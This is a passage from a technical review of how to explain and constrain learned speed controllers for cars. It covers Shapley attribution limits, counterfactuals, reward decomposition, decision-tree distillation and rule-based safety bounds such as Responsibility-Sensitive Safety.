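| Gap | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 25 m | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 60 m | +0.20 | +0.20 |

If half the reference states have a gap of 10 m and half a gap of 60 m, the base value is −0.2 for both controllers, so the gap's share at 30 m is +0.2 for both. But controller B presses the accelerator harder as the gap shrinks from 35 to 25 m. The share can't reflect this difference because the calculation never ran either controller at 35 or 25 m.

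Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their result covers every method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and if a model is a sum of separate one-input functions, each input must get the share it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. For any share and any behaviour near the state in question, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that combines the two. Someone who sees only the share therefore can't do reliably better than guessing. In the language of testing,

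specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based only on the share has a better trade-off. Nor does a share of zero show that the model ignores an input.

The theorem assumes that the reference states lie outside the neighbourhood being studied and that the models can represent piecewise linear functions. Networks like the LongiControl actor, whose units output zero when their sum is negative, are functions of this kind. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is why the shares in the first example correctly give the effect of replacing an input with its average.

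The theorem concerns the worst case, but training doesn't pick a network at random from everything the architecture can represent, so a controller that drives well may be unlikely to behave like controller B. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might produce helpful structure, and they tested for it by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular measurements and three of images. They then used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that examine only small changes around the actual state sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. None of the networks controlled a vehicle, so the result for speed controllers remains open, but anyone who wants to infer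 from a share what a controller would do next now needs to show that the inference is sound.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant inputs and non-zero for irrelevant ones. An input is relevant here if it belongs to a minimal set of input values that is enough to fix the output. For example, a controller might brake if either a lower speed limit or a slow car is ahead. If there is a lower limit and no slow car, the limit alone guarantees braking, so the absence of a slow car is irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally common in the reference set, the Shapley values for the decision to brake are +0.375 for the limit and −0.125 for the absence of a slow car.

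The negative share is defensible here, because the absence of a slow car does make braking less likely until one knows about the limit. A ranking that puts an irrelevant input above a relevant one is harder to defend. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such rankings can occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, but leaves open how common those functions are. The proofs do not directly cover speed controllers, which have continuous inputs and outputs, so they are a reason for caution but do not show how often the problem occurs in these controllers.

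Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know, then run the model repeatedly to find out. For a question about one input, they give the chance of success. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the command changes by at least 0.05 anywhere within 5 m of extra gap, and knows that it can't change by more than 0.1 per metre. Testing one randomly chosen gap then has a 20% chance of revealing such a change, and testing 20 has an almost 99% chance. For a harder question about ten inputs, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of such sensitivities without false alarms. For a small speed controller, those runs take less computation than the exact SHAP calculation in the previous section. But in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method would not extend easily to a cruise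 controller with 162 inputs.

### Explaining the command or its consequences

Even a perfect account of the command would not show whether the command was any good. This is where the distinction in the first section between explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions matters. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) set out a Shapley value for each in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. All three ask what changes when the controller knows only some of its inputs, but they measure different quantities:

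- For behaviour, the quantity is the probability of a particular action, averaged over the states that the controller meets and that match the known inputs.
- For outcomes, it is the expected return if the controller has to act on the known inputs in this one state and acts normally everywhere else.
- For predictions, it is an estimate of the return, for example the critic's, averaged in the same way as the behaviour.

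An outcome explanation could show that the controller is using an input badly, which the input's share of the command cannot show. If knowing the gap lowers the expected return, for example, an engineer has found a possible fault. But the return depends on the reward function. Dohmen and colleagues' controller with the symmetrical penalty scored well on its own reward function while speeding, so an outcome explanation based on that function would not have counted the speeding as a failure.

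A speed controller that decides ten times a second can correct a bad command a tenth of a second later, so hiding the speed limit from it for one step would probably change the return very little, even if the limit is essential to safe driving. An engineer would have to hide the limit for several seconds to measure its importance, which is a different calculation from the published one. The engineer would also have to adapt the behaviour definition, because it uses action probabilities and a DDPG controller returns a single number.

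Outcome explanations take a lot of computation because every set of inputs needs its own estimate of the return. Beechey and Şimşek reduce this computation by training further networks. One learns to estimate the controller's behaviour or return when some inputs are hidden, and another learns to predict the Shapley values for any state. A correction then makes these values add up to the right total. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method for estimating the Shapley values is exact if the network is flexible enough and its training finds the best possible solution. In practice neither condition is certain, and an assessor would have a second network to check. For a controller with only seven inputs, simulating the drives directly may be easier.

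### Tests an attribution should pass

Atrey, Clary and Jensen's *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examines how researchers use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It collects 46 claims that 11 papers made about trained game players. Only three had further experimental evidence to support them.

In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel that a trained player makes through the wall, which has popularly been read as a sign that it has learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues tested this claim by moving the tunnel. If the claim were right, the highlighting should have moved too, but the pattern did not carry over. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but should not count as explanations without a test.

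A speed controller has named inputs, so nobody has to guess whether a patch of pixels represents a car. But attributing importance to the next speed limit doesn't by itself show that the controller slows down in time for signs. Moving the sign in the simulator tests this. If the sign is 50 m further on, braking should begin about 50 m later. Changing the road instead of a single input also avoids impossible combinations of inputs.

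Engineers can also change the credited input directly and run the network again. The resulting change in the command does not always match the size of the input's share. In the earlier two-input example, a short gap had a share of −0.45, but restoring the long gap raises the command by 0.7. Engineers can reasonably require that inputs with large shares have larger effects than inputs with small ones. To test a whole ranking, an engineer can replace the inputs with reference values one after another, starting with the most credited. The command should move towards the base value faster than when the inputs are replaced in random order.

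Repeating the analysis with several reference sets takes little computation and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of set. For the rule at the start of this section, the conclusion that the limit and the speed together raised the command holds with both sets (increases of 0.25 and 0.10), but the conclusion that the limit raised the command does not hold with both. A conclusion that holds for only one set may still be right, but only about the comparison with that set.

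Another check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and repeat the explanation. If the explanation barely changes, it can't be showing what the controller learned. A coloured route diagram could look convincing even for a random network, because in any roughly linear network the attribution given to speed follows the speed curve along the route, and the weights affect only its size and sign. Exact SHAP values still add up to the random network's output, so the test mainly concerns approximate methods and how people interpret the diagrams.

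The most demanding test is to plant a known fault. An engineer could alter a good controller so that it ignores closing speed above 25 m/s, or behaves like controller B between 25 and 35 m. Colleagues who don't know which controller was altered would judge from the attributions alone whether each one is faulty. The test should include several sound controllers as well, because a method that makes every controller look faulty would also catch every planted fault. A later section covers how well people do at such tasks.

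Whether attribution reveals controller B's fault depends on how engineers use it. A single explanation at 30 m would miss the fault, but a plot of SHAP values at many gaps would reveal it. This is a fair defence of attribution. However, because the controller has only one input, that plot is just the command curve shifted by the base value, so an ordinary plot of the command against the gap would have revealed the same fault.

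### Can attributions warn of danger?

An attribution might be useful as a warning even if it is a poor explanation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, using three published driving networks that turn images from six cameras into a planned path. They divide the images into small regions and search for regions that reproduce the plan when kept and change it when removed. From the resulting map, they calculate how concentrated the attribution is overall, how spread out it is within each image, and how unevenly it is distributed across the cameras. They reason that a plan based on very little visual evidence is fragile.

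Yang and colleagues tested this on recorded drives from 150 scenes in the nuScenes dataset. The three measures combined had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the distance between the planned path and the one actually driven, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They scored 0.77 for predicting whether a planned path would overlap an obstacle, where 0.5 is chance. Measures of the number and position of objects in view scored only between 0.55 and 0.64. The result held for scenes kept out of the fitting. With a simpler attribution method, the score fell to 0.67.

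This is a helpful but weak alarm. Flagging the riskiest-looking tenth of the held-out cases caught 40 to 42% of the tenth with the largest path errors, against 10% by chance. About 60% of the worst cases therefore went unflagged, and about 60% of the flags were false alarms by this standard. Each explanation took between about 3 and 21 minutes to calculate, far too long for use while driving. The cars never drove the planned paths, so the study does not show whether a bad plan would have led to a crash or whether the next plan would have corrected it.

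A speed controller with seven numerical inputs differs considerably from the system in that study. It has no cameras to compare, and attribution concentrated on a few inputs is not necessarily a bad sign. When a car closes in fast on a stationary lorry, the gap and the closing speed should dominate, and an even spread of attribution would be more worrying. A similar study of speed controllers would take far fewer resources, but it would have to show that the attribution shares give better warning than time to collision, which any engineer can calculate without looking inside the controller.

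## What other kinds of explanation exist for a driving policy?

A car is travelling at 90 km/h, 60 m behind another car at the same speed and 80 m before a 60 km/h sign. To reach 60 km/h at the sign with steady braking of 2 m/s², the car should have started braking 87 m before the sign, but its learned controller is still holding 90 km/h. An engineer stops the recording here and asks why the car did not brake.

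SHAP would divide the credit for this command among the inputs, but it would not show how close the controller was to braking or how much reward it could get by waiting. Other methods can show these things, at least in principle. Researchers developed most of them on games and simulated robots, and hardly anyone seems to have tried them on a speed controller. The answers below for the 90 km/h case are therefore invented, but any results credited to a study are real.

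### What would have made it brake?

The engineer can run the controller again with one input changed, and keep changing it until the command turns to braking. The smallest change that does this is a counterfactual explanation. The search might give these results:

| Input | Actual value | Value at which the car brakes | Change as a share of the input's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the sign | 80 m | 55 m | 17% |
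| Next limit | 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 25% |
| Gap to the car ahead | 60 m | 33 m | 18% |
| Speed | 90 km/h | 98 km/h | 8% |

The first row is the most useful here. The car covers 25 m in a second, so the controller was about a second away from braking. The controller reacts to the sign, but too late, and from 55 m the car would need to brake at about 3.2 m/s². If no distance had made the controller brake, the engineer would suspect that the limit never reached the network.

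The method needs only the recorded inputs and a copy of the controller to run. But which change counts as smallest depends on how the engineer compares metres with kilometres per hour. Measured as a share of each input's range, the smallest change is the one in speed, and "it would have braked at 98 km/h" makes the late reaction to the sign sound like a matter of speed. A manufacturer with four true counterfactuals could show an investigator the most flattering one.

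If several inputs change at once, a smaller change in each may be enough. Finding the smallest such combination for a neural network can take a long time. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) ran this search on policies that play the video game Pong using seven inputs. For a decision-tree policy, each search took just under 2.9 seconds. For a neural network, the checking tool took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it searched much less precisely. Newer tools are probably faster.

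A counterfactual for a single command also doesn't show what happens next. The controller might brake at 55 m and release the brake at 50 m. To predict this, the engineer needs a simulator or another model of how the car responds. Zou, Perrusquia Guzman and Guo (2024), in *Explaining data-driven control in autonomous systems*, estimate such a model from data alongside the learned controller and build counterfactual explanations from both. They tested the method only in simulation.

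### When comfort outweighs safety

An ordinary critic combines all the objectives in one number, and reward decomposition keeps them apart. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The agent learns a separate estimate for each part of the reward, and the parts add up to the total:

Q(state, command) = Q_speed + Q_energy + Q_comfort + Q_safety

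To explain a choice between two commands, the engineer subtracts one set of estimates from the other. With invented numbers for the 90 km/h case:

| Part of the reward | Hold 90 km/h | Brake now | Advantage of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −3.00 | −3.04 | +0.04 |
| Energy | −1.42 | −1.40 | −0.02 |
| Comfort | −1.10 | −1.31 | +0.21 |
| Safety | −2.35 | −2.20 | −0.15 |
| Total | −7.87 | −7.95 | +0.08 |

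Holding comes out ahead by 0.08 because the comfort part outweighs the safety part. A table like this becomes hard to read with ten or more parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that together exceed all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages of holding add up to 0.17, and comfort alone exceeds them. A matching rule selects the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary, in this case safety. The short explanation is that the controller held its speed for comfort, despite the disadvantage in safety.

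The engineer should check the comfort estimate before trying the obvious repair, which is to give safety more weight. A car that waits has to brake harder later, and the estimate is supposed to include that braking. An advantage of 0.21 for holding suggests either that the controller will pass the sign without slowing down much or that the estimate is wrong. To check, the engineer can let the simulated car drive on from this point and add up the comfort penalties it receives.

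How the parts learn matters too. In the sound version, each part estimates its share of the reward if the agent keeps choosing the command with the best total. In an older version, called HRA, each part estimates its reward as if the agent will pursue that part alone. In the 90 km/h case, the safety estimate would then be based on the car braking at the next step, and the comfort estimate on it never braking hard. Both estimates would show little harm in holding speed now, although the car cannot do both.

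Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in a small grid world containing cliffs, gold and treasure. The HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. It estimated the value of gold as if it could still collect the gold later, so ending the game by taking the treasure looked like a loss. The grid was small enough to calculate the true values and compare the agents' estimates with them. Two other versions ended up with almost no error in their parts, while HRA's error stayed large.

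They also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They were surprised to find that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the agents' choices, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Designers often add these small extra rewards to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. A speed controller with a comfort penalty meant only to make driving smoother could have the same problem, and a decomposition would show it directly.

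*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) classes reward decomposition as an intrinsic method, meaning that developers build it into the agent's decision model. This suits an agent that compares commands by their estimated values, which the LongiControl actor does not do while it drives. An engineer could train separate critics for it afterwards, but they would only estimate the consequences of its commands, and the actor might hold 90 km/h where the critics' estimates are higher for braking. The two columns in the table differ by only one command lasting a tenth of a second, so their totals are close, and an error of 1% in one total would be enough to reverse the answer.

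### Which training drives taught it to wait?

A developer who kept a complete training log can try to trace the decision back to particular events. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for an agent that steers and works the pedals in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent uses a lookup table rather than a neural network. For each situation, described by seven coarse features, the table holds a value for each of nine actions. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent looks up its current situation and takes the action with the highest value.

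Each training step changes one entry in this table, and the log records every change in order, so replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the agent exactly. Irfan and colleagues define bad experiences as logged steps with a collision, a departure from the road, a failure to yield to a pedestrian or one of three minor hazards. They replay the log in two altered ways. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties, which separates the effect of the event from the effect of the penalty.

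The full driving task was a 232 m loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the SKIP and NEUTRALIZE agents never did. In an earlier training stage with a pedestrian, the original agent succeeded from 34 positions, the SKIP agent from 32 and the NEUTRALIZE agent from 10, so the penalties mattered much more there than the events themselves. In three of the six stages the changes made almost no difference.

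To explain a single decision, the method searches for the smallest group of bad experiences that, if removed or neutralised, changes the agent's choice. In one situation the agent steered left and braked. The search identified training episode 435, in which the agent had gone straight on with the accelerator pressed and left the road.

| Version of the log | Preference for "left and brake" over "straight and accelerate" |
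|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Episode 435's road departure kept without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Road departure removed | −1.49 |

The penalty accounted for about three-quarters of the difference between the complete log and the one without the event. Irfan and colleagues studied 47 decisions made shortly before an altered agent failed. In 46 of them, changing a small group of bad experiences, often just one, led the original agent to choose the failing agent's action. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never had this effect.

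In the 90 km/h case, such a search might lead to a drive in which the car braked before a lower speed limit and was hit from behind. The engineer could then check whether the simulated driver behind had behaved realistically. The study's list of CARLA events does not include speeding, so the engineer would have to add it.

But a controller may fail to brake because its training lacked something. If it rarely approached a 60 sign at 90 km/h, there is no logged event to remove, so the search would find either nothing or an event that tipped an almost even choice. Irfan and colleagues report that many of their agent's choices were nearly even, with a median difference of 0.009 between the two best actions, and that this may partly explain why removing such small groups of events was enough to change a choice.

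There are other reasons for caution. Bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates in the full task, and nobody compared removing them with removing the same number of ordinary updates. Each stage was trained only once. Replaying an altered log differs from training again, because a learner that had never left the road in episode 435 would then have driven somewhere else. When the original agent took over from a failing one at the explained decision, it reached the goal in three of nine cases, but without the experiences in question it reached the goal in none of them. This supports the explanations, although there were very few cases.

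Exact replay works because each update changes a single table entry. In a neural network, an update changes many weights at once, so it also affects the command in other situations. Irfan and colleagues write that such networks would need estimates of influence, and that the fidelity of these estimates would need its own checks. A developer could also retrain a small speed controller without the suspect drives, but would have to do so several times to separate the effect of those drives from chance differences between training runs.

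### A map of the whole policy

One late reaction to a sign may be an isolated fault or part of a pattern. To find out which, an engineer needs a summary of the whole policy. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) produces one by grouping similar recorded situations and drawing each group as a node in a diagram. Arrows between the nodes show which actions the agent takes and how often each leads to the next group. Each node also shows estimates of future reward and of the future risk of breaking a safety constraint. Two critics trained after the policy is finished supply these estimates, so the method works even if the policy's developers did not plan for explanation.

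For the car, one node might represent "fast, with a lower limit ahead". An arrow marked "hold speed, 80%" and a high risk estimate would suggest that the car often brakes late. But if the node groups signs 80 m away with signs 140 m away, its average risk can look acceptable because holding 90 km/h is harmless at 140 m.

Shefin and colleagues measured how well the diagrams matched five agents in a simulated navigation task. The diagrams predicted the action correctly in 63.4% of cases for an ordinary agent and in 31.7% to 42.8% for the other four, which were under attack or had extra protection. They state that the error in the risk estimates was below 33.5%, but their results show this for only one agent, and the error for the others ranged from 43.1% to 62.8%. An engineer could use such a diagram to choose where to test next, but not to determine whether the car brakes before a given sign.

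The explanation mainly helped Shefin and colleagues find where the agent was weak. They picked out the situations with the highest estimated risk, forced the agent to act badly there, and found that a 50% attack rate made it about 72% less safe. They then improved the agent by letting a separate policy take over whenever the estimated risk of an action was too high. This takeover works whether or not anyone has looked at the diagram, so they give the explanation too much credit when they describe safety as a product of explainability.

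### Explanations that arrive with the plan

The methods described so far explain a decision after the car has made it. The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons together with each planned path. It learns from recorded human driving, not by reinforcement learning. Training also penalises it for breaking rules about collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress towards the goal.

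For each rule, Ye and colleagues calculate how strongly a small change in the planned path would change the penalty, and call the result the rule's pressure. A small additional network learns to predict the six pressures from the scene and the path, so that the car can display them while driving. For the speed limit, the penalty at each point of the path is roughly

penalty = (planned speed − limit)² / scale² if the planned speed is above the limit, and 0 otherwise

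If the car's plan continues at 90 km/h past the 60 sign, the speed-limit pressure is high. This gives the engineer a useful warning that the plan would break the limit, but it doesn't explain why the planner produced that plan. If the car slows down in time, the penalty and the pressure are both close to zero, even though the car brakes because of the sign. The pressures therefore show which rules a plan is breaking or about to break, but not which rules shaped it.

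Ye and colleagues also checked whether high pressure is followed by high risk of the matching kind, within two seconds for collisions and eight seconds for speed limits. They report a stable relationship in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives. This again tests the pressures as a warning of risk. The rules did change the driving. In the hardest set of scenarios, the collision-avoidance score rose from 86.95 to 92.10 and the speed-limit score from 97.39 to 98.29, while the progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07. In another set, the overall score fell from 82.70 to 81.37 because the planner made less progress.

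Some driving systems generate explanations in words. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work in which a system writes an explanation based on the parts of the camera image that received most attention. For the 90 km/h case, it might write, "Keeping speed because the road ahead is clear." A passenger can easily understand this, but a network trained on human explanations may produce what a person would have said, even if the controller held its speed for a different reason. Basing the sentence on attention doesn't guarantee that it gives the real reason either, since Bellotti and colleagues found that attention and SHAP values pointed to different vehicles in the same controller.

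A language model that drives the car can write a reason before it gives a command, but the command may not depend on that reason. An engineer can test this by editing the text, for example replacing "the limit stays at 90" with "the limit falls to 60", and checking whether the car brakes. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a learned speed controller, so for now written reasons are weak evidence of how such a controller works.

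### A copy that people can read

With a decision tree, the engineer could follow the decision to hold 90 km/h line by line:

- Is the next limit 70 km/h or lower? Yes.
- Is the car faster than 80 km/h? Yes.
- Is the sign 60 m away or closer? No, so hold the speed.

The fault is in the last line, and changing 60 m to 90 m would correct it for this approach. Policy distillation can produce such a tree from a neural network.

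VIPER, the distillation method of Bastani and colleagues, first records what the network does. A decision tree trained only on these recordings would handle its own mistakes poorly, because a good network rarely gets into the situations that follow them. VIPER therefore lets the tree drive, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the recordings so far. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

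It also makes the tree concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Each recorded situation gets the weight

weight = value of the network's action − value of the worst action

A wrong command for a tenth of a second matters little on an open road but more just before a lower speed limit, so the tree's training puts more weight on matching the network there.

Bastani and colleagues use an invented row of states to show why counting how often a copy agrees with the original policy is not enough. The best policy walks left and turns off at one state to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at that state, and collects nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the best one. Similarly, a tree that matches a speed controller in 99% of decisions may still be a poor guide to it. At ten decisions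 a second, the tree would disagree with the controller 360 times an hour, and those disagreements could all occur just before the speed limit changes.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score of the tree | Score of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated two-legged robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

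The first three trees lost nothing, and the last lost about 4%. The last task is the most like speed control, because its commands can take any value within a range, while the other three tasks offer only two or three actions. It also needed by far the largest tree.

A tree of that size is hardly readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind a single decision in a deep VIPER tree, but no person could work through the calculation unaided. Large trees are therefore acceptable as local explanations but poor as global ones. *SOS* (2019) gives a speed-control example in which a car must keep a safe distance from another. An existing tool calculated a strategy with almost six million entries, which a tree represented with about 2,713 nodes. Allowing the car to keep a larger distance than necessary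 reduced the tree to 1,247 nodes. If such a tree is well balanced, an engineer can follow one decision in about ten steps, but would need to read more than 600 leaves to know everything the car might do.

Carmakers already use look-up tables, another readable form of policy. Laflamme notes that these tables are hard to optimise, but simple, transparent and easy to fit into approval procedures. Her method uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control a vehicle's powertrain, distils the network into a tree and converts the tree into a table.

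### What the tree made possible to check

Simplifying a policy can help engineers find and fix failures that testing misses. The simplified Pong tree had a perfect score in its test games, but Bastani and colleagues used software to search for any starting position from which the player could lose, and found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They added one rule at the top of the tree, ran the search again and proved that no losing position remained, all in under five seconds.

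The original network did not lose from that position, so the copy had introduced a fault of its own. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. In the pole-balancing task, the network and a tree distilled from it both scored perfectly but were not stable, since they kept the pole up but did not reliably bring it back to rest. To get a tree they could prove stable near the upright position, Bastani and colleagues had to train it on a conventional controller instead.

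In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) apply this approach to driving. They train a neural policy with safety distances built into the task, then extract a decision tree from it with a procedure designed to preserve safety. They report that the tree is easy to interpret and safer than the original network. They also prove that it avoids all catastrophic events if the car and the traffic follow linearised equations of motion, which approximate the true curves with straight lines.

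Real tyres and brakes follow such equations only roughly, especially in hard braking, so the proof is weakest in the manoeuvres where it matters most. It also covers only part of the car. *AI framework for autonomous systems*, from Fraunhofer IIS, the institute behind the study, places the learned policy after perception and before the planning of the exact motion. If the camera misses the 60 km/h sign, a provably safe tree can still keep the car at 90 km/h.

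A readable form does not make every proof possible either. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) show that no procedure can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a decision tree is safe, even when the system follows the simplest equations of motion. They do verify several distilled trees, so verification may still succeed for a particular car.

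### Should the readable version drive?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models. She argues that people should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain models they can't read. An explanation that matched a network everywhere would be as complicated as the network, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly where the inputs are few and meaningful. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies similar reasoning to driving, where engineers need to inspect a learned policy before they use it.

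A speed controller has few named inputs, so it seems a good candidate for a readable policy. Developers can build one without a neural network to imitate. Saulières counts 54 works that build a readable policy directly and 34 that distil one from a network. Small trees trained directly by reinforcement learning have matched neural networks in some simulated driving tasks, which supports Rudin's doubts about the trade-off between readability and performance. But the two-legged robot's policy had 9,757 nodes, which suggests that a policy meant to be readable can become too large to read when the task demands fine control. According to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single tree also often becomes too large to explain a safety monitor's decisions, so the paper proposes a hierarchy of smaller trees.

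A tree that imitates a deployed network may differ from it in the cases that matter, as the Pong tree did. This is a common objection to proposals for readable models, and it counts against using a tree to explain a network. It does not apply to Rudin's proposal, in which the tree itself makes the decisions.

Suppose that the network in the 90 km/h case begins to brake 55 m before the sign, and that the decision tree trained to imitate it begins at 60 m. If the tree controls the car, an engineer can remove the late braking by changing 60 m to 90 m in the tree, then repeat the tests. The same edit has no effect on the car's braking if the network is still in control.

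## What can limit unsafe speed commands without explaining them?

An engineer who can't edit a network can still limit what it does to the car. In the 90 km/h example, a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the brakes could start slowing the car 87 m before the 60 km/h sign, whatever the network commands. The engineer could write this code without knowing why the network was late to slow down.

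Longitudinal driving suits this approach because whether a speed is safe depends largely on a few measured quantities: the car's own speed, the gap, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance to the next limit. The physics is also simple. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres, whereas there is no comparably short formula for predicting whether a child at the roadside is about to step out.

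### How much room does a car need?

Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, turned this physics into a rule for following another vehicle. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is intended to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. Under that duty, a driver has to allow for reasonable mistakes by others, but not for everything they could physically do.

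The rule assumes a bad case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at its hardest, b_ahead. The following car accelerates at a rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_own.

During the response time the following car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + aρ)² / (2b_own). The car ahead, which started at speed v_ahead, covers v_ahead² / (2b_ahead) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

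safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_own) − v_ahead² / (2b_ahead)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Comparing only the stopping points is enough if the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the one behind. Otherwise, the cars could come closest before they stop, and the formula could give too short a gap.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during it. The following car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s². The safe gap is

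30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 m

This is about 3.4 seconds of driving, far more than most people leave. Other assumptions about braking change it a great deal:

| Own braking (m/s²) | Braking ahead (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 145.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 102.75 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 60.1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 38.75 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 84.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 46.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Unlimited | 159.0 | 5.3 |

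In Zhu and colleagues' reward function, the headway score peaked at about 1.3 seconds. Under these assumptions, that headway is safe at 30 m/s only if both cars brake at 8 m/s².

A car can't measure how hard the car ahead is able to brake, so it has to assume a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that assumed unlimited braking would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the braking values that cars assume. A gap calculated this way is safe only if the car ahead brakes no harder than the chosen limit.

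When the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the car to brake at b_own or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This prevents a collision because the gap was just long enough when the danger began. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so the guarantee covers a trip of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rule in a formal model and gives longitudinal safety as a theorem, with separate versions for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

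### The same calculation for a speed limit

Braking at b takes 2b off the square of the speed for every metre travelled. A car that has to be down to the next limit in d metres must therefore keep to

speed ≤ √(next limit² + 2 × b × d)

With gentle braking of 2 m/s² and a 60 km/h sign 50 m ahead, the speed bound is √(277.8 + 200) = 21.9 m/s, or about 79 km/h. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the bound falls to about 75 km/h. Without that delay, if the engineer assumes braking of 4 m/s², the bound rises to about 94 km/h, but passengers will feel the harder braking.

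The bound works only for speed limits already available to the car. Slowing from 120 to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 208 m, but the controllers trained on the LongiControl road have a preview of only 150 m. The engineer would have to extend the preview, accept harder braking or lower the car's top speed.

Koch, Roeser and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud-Based Reinforcement Learning in Automotive Control Function Development*, list guarantees of this kind for a speed-limit-aware controller in simulation. Their policy has 17 inputs, including the current and next speed limits, the safe speed for the next bend and the state of the traffic lights. The function around the policy guarantees compliance with speed limits, keeps a minimum gap, limits the speed in bends and prevents the car from running red lights. One of the policy's inputs is a "safe acceleration", which can be as low as −4 m/s², but the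 policy can command no lower than −2 m/s², so any harder braking than that has to come from outside it.

### Putting the bounds between the network and the brakes

A safety monitor is a separate, rule-based component that checks each command before the car carries it out. It calculates what the speed, the gap and the distance to the sign would be one step later. The monitor passes the command on if these values satisfy the bounds, and otherwise substitutes a command that keeps them within the bounds.

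Suppose a car is travelling at 79 km/h, 50 m before the 60 km/h sign, and its network commands it to hold that speed. A tenth of a second later, the car would be about 2 m closer to the sign, where the bound is 78 km/h, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes at 2 m/s².

Each bound sets a maximum acceleration, so a monitor can calculate this limit for every vehicle and sign ahead and apply the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions partly so that these requirements could never contradict one another. The monitor doesn't use the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without changing the monitor.

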